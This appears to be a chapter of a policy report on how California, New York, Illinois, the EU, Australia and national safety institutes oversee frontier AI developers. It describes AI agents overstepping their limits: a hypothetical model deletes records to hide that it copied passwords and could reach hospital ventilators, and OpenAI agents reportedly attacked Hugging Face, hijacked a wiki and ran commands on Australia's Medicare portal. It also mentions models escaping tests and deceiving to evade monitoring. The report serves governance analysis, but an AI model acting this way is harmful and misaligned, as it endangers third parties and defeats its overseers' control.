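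Suppose Halden AI, the imaginary company from earlier, now earns $2 billion a year and uses an unreleased model to write its own code. On 3 March 2027 one of its programmers discovers that the model has been deleting records to hide that it copied passwords. Nobody is hurt, so this is not a reportable loss of control. But deception is also reportable if the model used it to get round the company's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Halden has to judge whether the incident shows such a risk, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it does not.

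If Halden decides that the incident qualifies, it must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services by 18 March, 15 days after discovering it. The report must give the date, briefly describe the incident and explain why it qualifies. If Halden finds on 6 March that the model has used the passwords to enter a hospital's network and could switch off the ventilators, Halden has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police.

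The state cannot order Halden to turn the model off. If Halden promised in its framework to suspend any model that tampers with records, it breaks the law by keeping this one running. Otherwise, it can keep the model running. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise little in its framework.

If Halden fails to report the incident, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05 per cent of the company's revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In the hospital case, a model that cost $300 million to train could have brought a penalty of $30 million.

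SB 53 may not protect the programmer who found the deleted records. Its main protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Halden could not lawfully punish a colleague on the safety team for warning the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. Earlier drafts also covered contractors, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The programmer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, so it would be of little use if Halden's conduct was dangerous but legal.

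From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. Voters might learn that several models deceived their developers, but not which models.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect in January 2026. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity risk it rated "high" under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

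OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

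The dispute matters beyond this one model because a framework hardly binds a company that can decide what it means on the day of a release. But if the framework is ambiguous, a judge might hesitate to penalise the company for reading it in a plausible way. Legislators could remove the problem by requiring companies to publish any clarification before a release.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty is publicly known. The state can obtain a penalty only through a civil action, which would normally leave a court record, but an investigation that ended without a lawsuit might leave no public record. The office was still building its expertise. A few months earlier, Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block.

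### The idea of licensed private regulators

A framework that a company writes for itself is only as strict as the company wants, but a government agency may not have the engineers to write a better one. In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed using licensed private regulators instead, an idea they developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license regulators that could show they knew how to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and inspect the developer. The government would supervise the regulators and revoke the licence of any that fell short.

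Hadfield and Clark expected the regulators to compete. A regulator that found a cheaper or less intrusive way to reach the required results would attract more customers, so it would have a reason to pay for engineers and better monitoring tools. A government department has no such incentive and usually cannot match the industry's salaries.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House in 2025, proposed a similar design that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* because he distrusts central regulators. He argued that a central agency would have to fix its rules before anyone knew which safety practices worked, and that its authority over a technology with so many uses would tempt politicians and companies to fight for control of it. Under his scheme, developers could choose to seek certification from a private body authorised by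 the government. In return, the law would protect them from some lawsuits over what their customers did with the models. People injured by someone who had a certified model's help would therefore lose part of their right to sue. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify*.

Both schemes invite the objection that companies will choose the most lenient overseer. Banks did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors of AI models are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, as reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

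Hadfield and Clark reply that the government sets the required results and can withdraw a regulator's licence, so a regulator cannot win customers by accepting worse results. That works if the government can see the results in time, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients together have a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 2 per cent chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the lenient one 90 per cent, so the government would most likely see two clean records. It would do better to judge regulators by smaller failures, such as agents escaping from tests, which are common enough for a comparison if everyone counts them the same way.

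The government could also stop companies from choosing their auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Auditors in the experiment were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. This is good evidence that the method of payment matters. The scheme would be harder to copy for AI, because a second inspector can measure smoke again but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

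### What SB 813 kept

SB 813 started out close to Ball's scheme. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. The original bill would have let private bodies certify AI systems, and certification could have helped protect developers from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By January 2026 the bill also proposed a state commission to oversee these bodies. The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the commission nor the liability protection.

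The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. They may take payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending an organisation that misleads it or has a conflict of interest. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

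The law therefore keeps some of Hadfield and Clark's supervision of the overseers, but it does not compel developers to hire an overseer, so the overseers have no power. McNerney's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the scheme voluntary. The law also sets no results for developers to achieve, and missing a standard does not by itself make a company liable. It keeps almost none of Ball's reward for joining. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

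AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The two laws could make it easier for a business customer who insists on an audit to find a trustworthy auditor, but a developer can still refuse to be audited. Legislators did not make audits compulsory, even though OpenAI had admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face about six weeks before the Senate gave SB 813 its final approval by 37 votes to none.

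It did have a later effect. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and convened four experts, including Hadfield, to propose stronger ones. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) links their 18 November recommendations to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from tests. The table compares the recommendations with the earlier measures.

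| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Experts' proposals (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Company's protocol, plus a duty of reasonable care | Company's own framework | No new duty | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No restriction | No restriction | Power to cap the use of AI to design its successors |
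| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No duty | No duty | Developer must show it can; state can order it in an emergency |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | Voluntary | Compulsory, by licensed auditors |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No change | 48 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on risk | No change | Contractors and former employees added |

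The proposal to license auditors, and to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or skill, is much closer to Hadfield's original idea than SB 813 is. The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, as in the Gujarat experiment. The power to order a shutdown goes further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down a model but left the decision to them unless a court intervened.

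None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and CalMatters notes that many people expect him to run for president. He therefore has reasons to announce bold plans that someone else must carry out. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

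### New York and Illinois

New York, like California, ended up with a weaker law than the one its legislature first passed. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the bar on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the law kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

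Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The full audit goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, while the public gets a redacted summary. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that both safety advocates and industry supported the bill. The maximum penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

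Lawyers disagree about when some Illinois duties begin. Wilson Sonsini says that most provisions apply from January 2027, with the framework and audit duties following later. The National Law Review says that incident reporting and whistleblower protection also begin in January 2028. Either way, audits will not start until 2028, and auditors will have to pass a company that has followed its framework, even if the framework is weak. The audit requirement may still help California's scheme, because developers that need an auditor for Illinois would have a reason to hire one designated by California.

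The strictest state can in effect set the standard for the others. If Halden's incident qualified in both New York and California, Halden would have to describe it to New York within three days, so California's longer 15-day deadline would save it little work. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer could hardly avoid them all.

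### Federal attempts at pre-emption

Congress could displace all of these laws with a federal statute, and has considered several. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another Republican attempt that November, which also failed. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

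An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law when Congress has legislated, or when an agency makes rules under powers Congress gave it. The Federal Trade Commission tried the latter in July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore already void. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The commission's argument is weak for frontier models because there is hardly any federal regulation of them for state laws to conflict with.

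Federal pressure may have blocked or weakened state AI legislation without preempting any law. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill based on the same ideas as SB 53. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing to overturn Colorado's broader AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. Federal pressure is less clearly the cause there, because the governor had wanted changes since signing the original law in 2024.

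The industry's main argument is that companies need one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The argument has some force for a small business that sells software in 50 states, but less for frontier developers, which are large and face only three similar state laws.

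Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the leading federal bill on these developers in June 2026. The draft would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing such pre-emption. The two representatives introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would rule out much of what Newsom's experts have proposed. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

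After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a floor, leaving stricter state laws in force and overriding weaker ones. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The full text is not public, and the bill's effect will depend largely on how it defines a stricter law. For example, a state might require reports within 48 hours but only for incidents that injure someone, while the federal rule allows a week but covers every escape from a test. Each would be stricter in one respect, and courts would have to decide whether the state's rule survived.

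As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that displaces state rules on frontier AI. The new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place. Until a federal statute passes, California can adopt its experts' proposals, although the Justice Department's task force could challenge the resulting rules in court.

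## How Europe and Australia deal with developers based abroad

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff, computers and models are in the United States, so the European Union and Australia cannot serve a subpoena on OpenAI at its San Francisco headquarters, as California can. They have to find something a developer owns or wants within their own territory. Under its AI law, the EU controls access to a market of about 450 million people. Australia has about 28 million people and no such law yet. When an OpenAI agent broke into a government website there in June 2026, Australia relied mainly on a parliamentary hearing.

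### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Article 54 requires companies based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative must keep the model's technical documents and answer questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. This gives officials a contact inside the EU, although the representative may know little about how the company's engineers abroad test their models.

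Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from hackers. These duties still apply if the model is given away under an open licence, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

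Independent experts wrote a code of practice with more detail on how to meet these duties, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale.

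The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 for other harms. Article 55 of the Act requires only that providers report "without undue delay", although Fortune (2026) attributes the two-day and 15-day limits to it. A company that has not signed the code could therefore argue that it may take longer.

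OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code went far beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that refuse the code must still comply with the Act. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while Meta must show this in some other way and can expect more questions from regulators. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to sign the code than to join California's voluntary audit scheme, which isn't tied to any legal duty.

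### From a request for information to a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It normally starts with a formal request for information under Article 91. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for misleading answers. If the answers leave doubts, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of 60 scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

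The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request to withdraw a model, but it cannot shut down a server in Texas. A withdrawal would therefore depend on whether the company feared further fines and whether European customers kept paying for a model the Commission had rejected.

The new powers make the most difference to the Commission's access to models, which used to depend on the developer's consent. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos, which Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested. Since August, a developer that refuses access for an evaluation has risked a fine. The Commission also needs somewhere to run the models, and in September it was still building its own secure test environments,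 according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise.

The only outsiders with a formal role in enforcement are businesses that build products on a model, which can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* expects such complaints to supply the facts for some inquiries. These businesses thus have part of the role that tripartism reserves for a public interest group, but they may not want to anger a supplier.

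### The maximum fine and the loss of the market

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine of 3 per cent would be €1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

The cost of losing the European market depends on how much of its revenue the company earns there. The table shows three possibilities, assuming the company would save an amount equal to half the lost revenue by no longer paying for the computing power and staff to serve European customers.

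| Europe's share of revenue | Sales lost in a year | Loss after savings | Multiple of the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | €4 billion | €2 billion | 1.7 |
| 20 per cent | €8 billion | €4 billion | 3.3 |
| 30 per cent | €12 billion | €6 billion | 5 |

On these assumptions, a year's exclusion costs more than the fine whenever Europe supplies over 6 per cent of revenue. But the Commission is much less likely to exclude a company than to fine it, because exclusion also hurts Europeans. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) distinguishes a state's legal authority over a service from its practical ability to do without it. A hospital that leaves its cloud provider may have to rewrite software, move large amounts of data and retrain staff, and one that loses its AI model could face similar work.

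The United States might also retaliate. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In December 2025 his trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over these laws, and named Mistral among the possible targets.

A fine is more credible but may not deter a company in a hurry. If the developer in the example thinks it has a one in four chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is €300 million, less than three days' revenue. It might accept that to release a model a month before a rival. However, a company may change its conduct even after a fine that is small relative to its revenue. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms. In September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its own services. The fine was well under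 1 per cent of its yearly revenue, so Google may have been more worried about further penalties.

### The requests of August and October 2026

The Commission sent its first requests in late August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 links the figure of 30 to the safety questions instead, but Mondaq's account is more specific. The recipients included Chinese as well as American companies.

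In October the European Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. They replied on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* on the French technology site KultureGeek. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had fined neither company.

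Any proceedings would have to settle whether the Act covers a laboratory test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market. Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this broad reading to cause the first legal battles.

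The official's argument has a weakness. The Act defines putting a model on the market as supplying it, and an agent that breaks into a company isn't supplying that company with anything. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from using it. Only one of the two models in the Hugging Face test was unreleased. If the other was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI will find it harder to rely on the exemption.

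OpenAI may also object that the attack ended on 13 July, almost three weeks before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The duties already applied, but the company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before that date. The Commission would avoid this problem if it relied on an incident from after 2 August that affected someone in Europe.

### What the 2026 amendment delayed

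While the Commission was gaining these powers, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. According to the National Law Review, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the strict rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

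In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission at first said there would be no pause, but in November it proposed one, explaining that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Trump administration had also been pushing for weaker European technology rules.

The companies had wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models too, but it did not, so it did little to relieve frontier developers of their duties as makers of models. The amended Act also lets the AI Office interview people and inspect premises when it investigates an AI system, such as a chatbot, whose provider also made the underlying model. But its inspectors would still need American cooperation to enter a laboratory in San Francisco.

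### The agent in the Medicare portal

Australia has no equivalent of the AI Act. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, describe a patchwork of general laws on subjects such as privacy, competition and consumer protection. None of them set a clear deadline for a developer to report that its agent had broken into someone else's computer.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface without a password. It then read parts of some internal files, listed others, and created a small test file.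 OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The portal held only aggregate figures, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale*, an Albanian report that relays Reuters.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The table divides the delay according to who could have shortened each part.

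| Period | Length | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI monitors its agents |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI reports what it knows |
| Until the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard | 9 days | The agency passes on the warning |

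OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and spent several more days confirming that the weakness was real. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the time between the company noticing the breach and reporting it. The longest part of the delay came from poor monitoring.

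The European Commission heard about other incidents sooner. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their agents' attacks before announcing them, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. OpenAI cannot have told them long before its announcement, because it went public only a day after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI also sent the Commission a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. Still, both companies knew which office in Brussels to notify and had a legal reason to do so.

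### The October hearing

Both houses of the Australian Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email. The opposition proposed it and the government agreed. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the Medicare breach in late September. OpenAI and Anthropic did not attend a separate Senate committee's hearing on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had asked for another date.

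On 6 October both companies appeared before the joint committee in Sydney. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had flown from the United States. He began by apologising, saying the company should have told those affected much sooner but had wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, and had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' conduct.

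Kwon also said that OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents. This was a small concession, since the EU already had a similar requirement and the Australian government was considering one. He did not accept all the blame, and suggested that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites.

Australian parliamentary committees can do little to a witness who stays abroad. The houses of Parliament can authorise committees to summon witnesses and demand documents, and can punish people who refuse. But a 1987 statute caps fines for companies at A$25,000, and a summons has little force overseas. In 2023 Alan Joyce, former head of the airline Qantas, stayed in Europe during a Senate inquiry. Mondaq's *The criminal offence of contempt of an Australian Senate inquiry* reports that he faced threats of an arrest warrant, but the committee finished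 without hearing from him. Sam Altman declined to appear before a committee in Sydney, which could not compel him to attend. The committee also could not examine OpenAI's models or order the company to stop a test.

OpenAI therefore probably came for commercial and political reasons. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the government wanted American AI companies to invest in Australia. OpenAI wanted to expand there, and had signed a memorandum with the Australian company NextDC in December 2025 about a large data centre in Sydney. It also had to win over a wary public. In an August survey, taken before news of the breach, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

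Outsiders can't easily check some of Kwon's claims, such as that OpenAI now uses a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to keep its models aligned with what people intend. They can more easily check his claim that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which he credited to an alarm that sounds when a model in training misuses the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* dates OpenAI's report to the state to the week before the hearing, so the questions in Sydney cannot have caused it. Albanese's public criticism may have encouraged OpenAI to report faster, but by then the company was also under investigation in California.

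Parliament learned more from its own government than from OpenAI. Senator Fatima Payman requested the government's correspondence about the breach, and a minister released it on 23 November. It shows delays by both officials and the company.

### What Australia plans to do

On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to show security agencies new models early as a condition of training models in Australia. AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government was accused of vetting the letter and that one senator worried about interference. If the government did vet it, the advice may reflect what ministers had already decided to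 accept.

On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review of the breach. Developers would have to report incidents promptly, allow independent evaluations and publish their safety frameworks. The government will also consider making it a crime to develop a model that does harm if the developer failed to take reasonable precautions, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays The Guardian.

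By 24 August, more than two weeks before OpenAI's email, Webb and colleagues were already describing the government's plan for mandatory AI standards, with legislation early in 2027. The breach therefore did not start this effort. The breach and the hearing more likely influenced the standards' content, especially the reporting rules.

The committee's final report followed in late November, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) points out that none of them changes the law by itself. Under the recommendations, evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Regulators could not use a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, although they could investigate independently and penalise it on other evidence. This would encourage honest reporting, but it could also let a careless developer protect itself by reporting quickly.

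The Australian government has some influence over companies that want to build data centres in Australia, because they need land and electricity there. But conditions on Australian sites would not affect a developer that trains its models only in the United States. The committee suggests that the international network of government AI safety institutes could check such developers. This would work only if foreign institutes have access themselves and their governments are willing to share what the institutes find.

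### Whether European rules spread

If companies applied European rules everywhere, Australia would get much of the benefit of those rules without having to threaten any company. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that companies adopt the strictest rules of a large market worldwide when making separate versions would cost more. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already follow them.

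OpenAI showed such a preference in 2025, when it asked California's governor to accept compliance with European rules in place of the state's own. South Korea borrowed from Europe for its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Much like the EU's AI Act, it sorts AI uses by risk and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Australia's proposals on incident reports and outside evaluation also resemble the European code, but its government has ruled out a single AI law for the whole economy.

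Companies have also kept products out of Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, barred people and companies based in the EU from using its models that handle images as well as text. In September 2025 Apple held back live translation through its earphones in the EU, then introduced it a few months later. Neither case shows that the AI Act drove a model away. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, and the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models when Meta wrote its licence.

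Mythos was the most important model that Europeans could not get in 2026. Anthropic withheld it from almost everybody, so European law does not explain its absence. European companies and officials still faced the risk that others would use such a model against them.

Bradford's theory can explain both patterns. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer does it once and sells much the same model everywhere. If the developer tests the model or fixes a flaw to satisfy European regulators, Australian customers benefit too. But it can easily change a licence or switch off a feature for one region. European rules are therefore more likely to spread when they govern how a company builds and tests a model than when they govern who may use it. A company can also report to European regulators without telling the Australian government anything. Australia could ask for copies of the reports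 that developers already prepare for the AI Office, which would take them little extra work and give them little reason to leave the Australian market.

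## Government testing of models by voluntary agreement

The Australian committee's idea of relying on foreign safety institutes depends on how much access those institutes have to models. The two most experienced are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, now called CAISI. Both test models before release, but no law in either country requires developers to submit them.

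### How the institutes get models

The British government set up AISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could test for national security risks because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. AISI is part of a government department, so ministers answer to Parliament for it, but Parliament has never given it a legal right to inspect models.

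AISI therefore negotiates with each company. Google DeepMind agreed to share proprietary models and data for joint research, and to publish findings with the institute (Google DeepMind, 2025). Microsoft announced a testing agreement in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

The Biden administration founded the American body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within NIST, the federal standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It had its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by the time FedScoop published *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

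OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American institute review their models, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported. They had renegotiated their agreements by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones. CAISI said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. Meta is not among these five companies, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described them as all the major American labs.

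CAISSI does technical work but is exposed to politics. Congress has not given it permanent legal standing. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days, and Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. CAISSI looks for dangers in American models, but its mission also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

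### What the institutes publish, and what happens if a developer refuses

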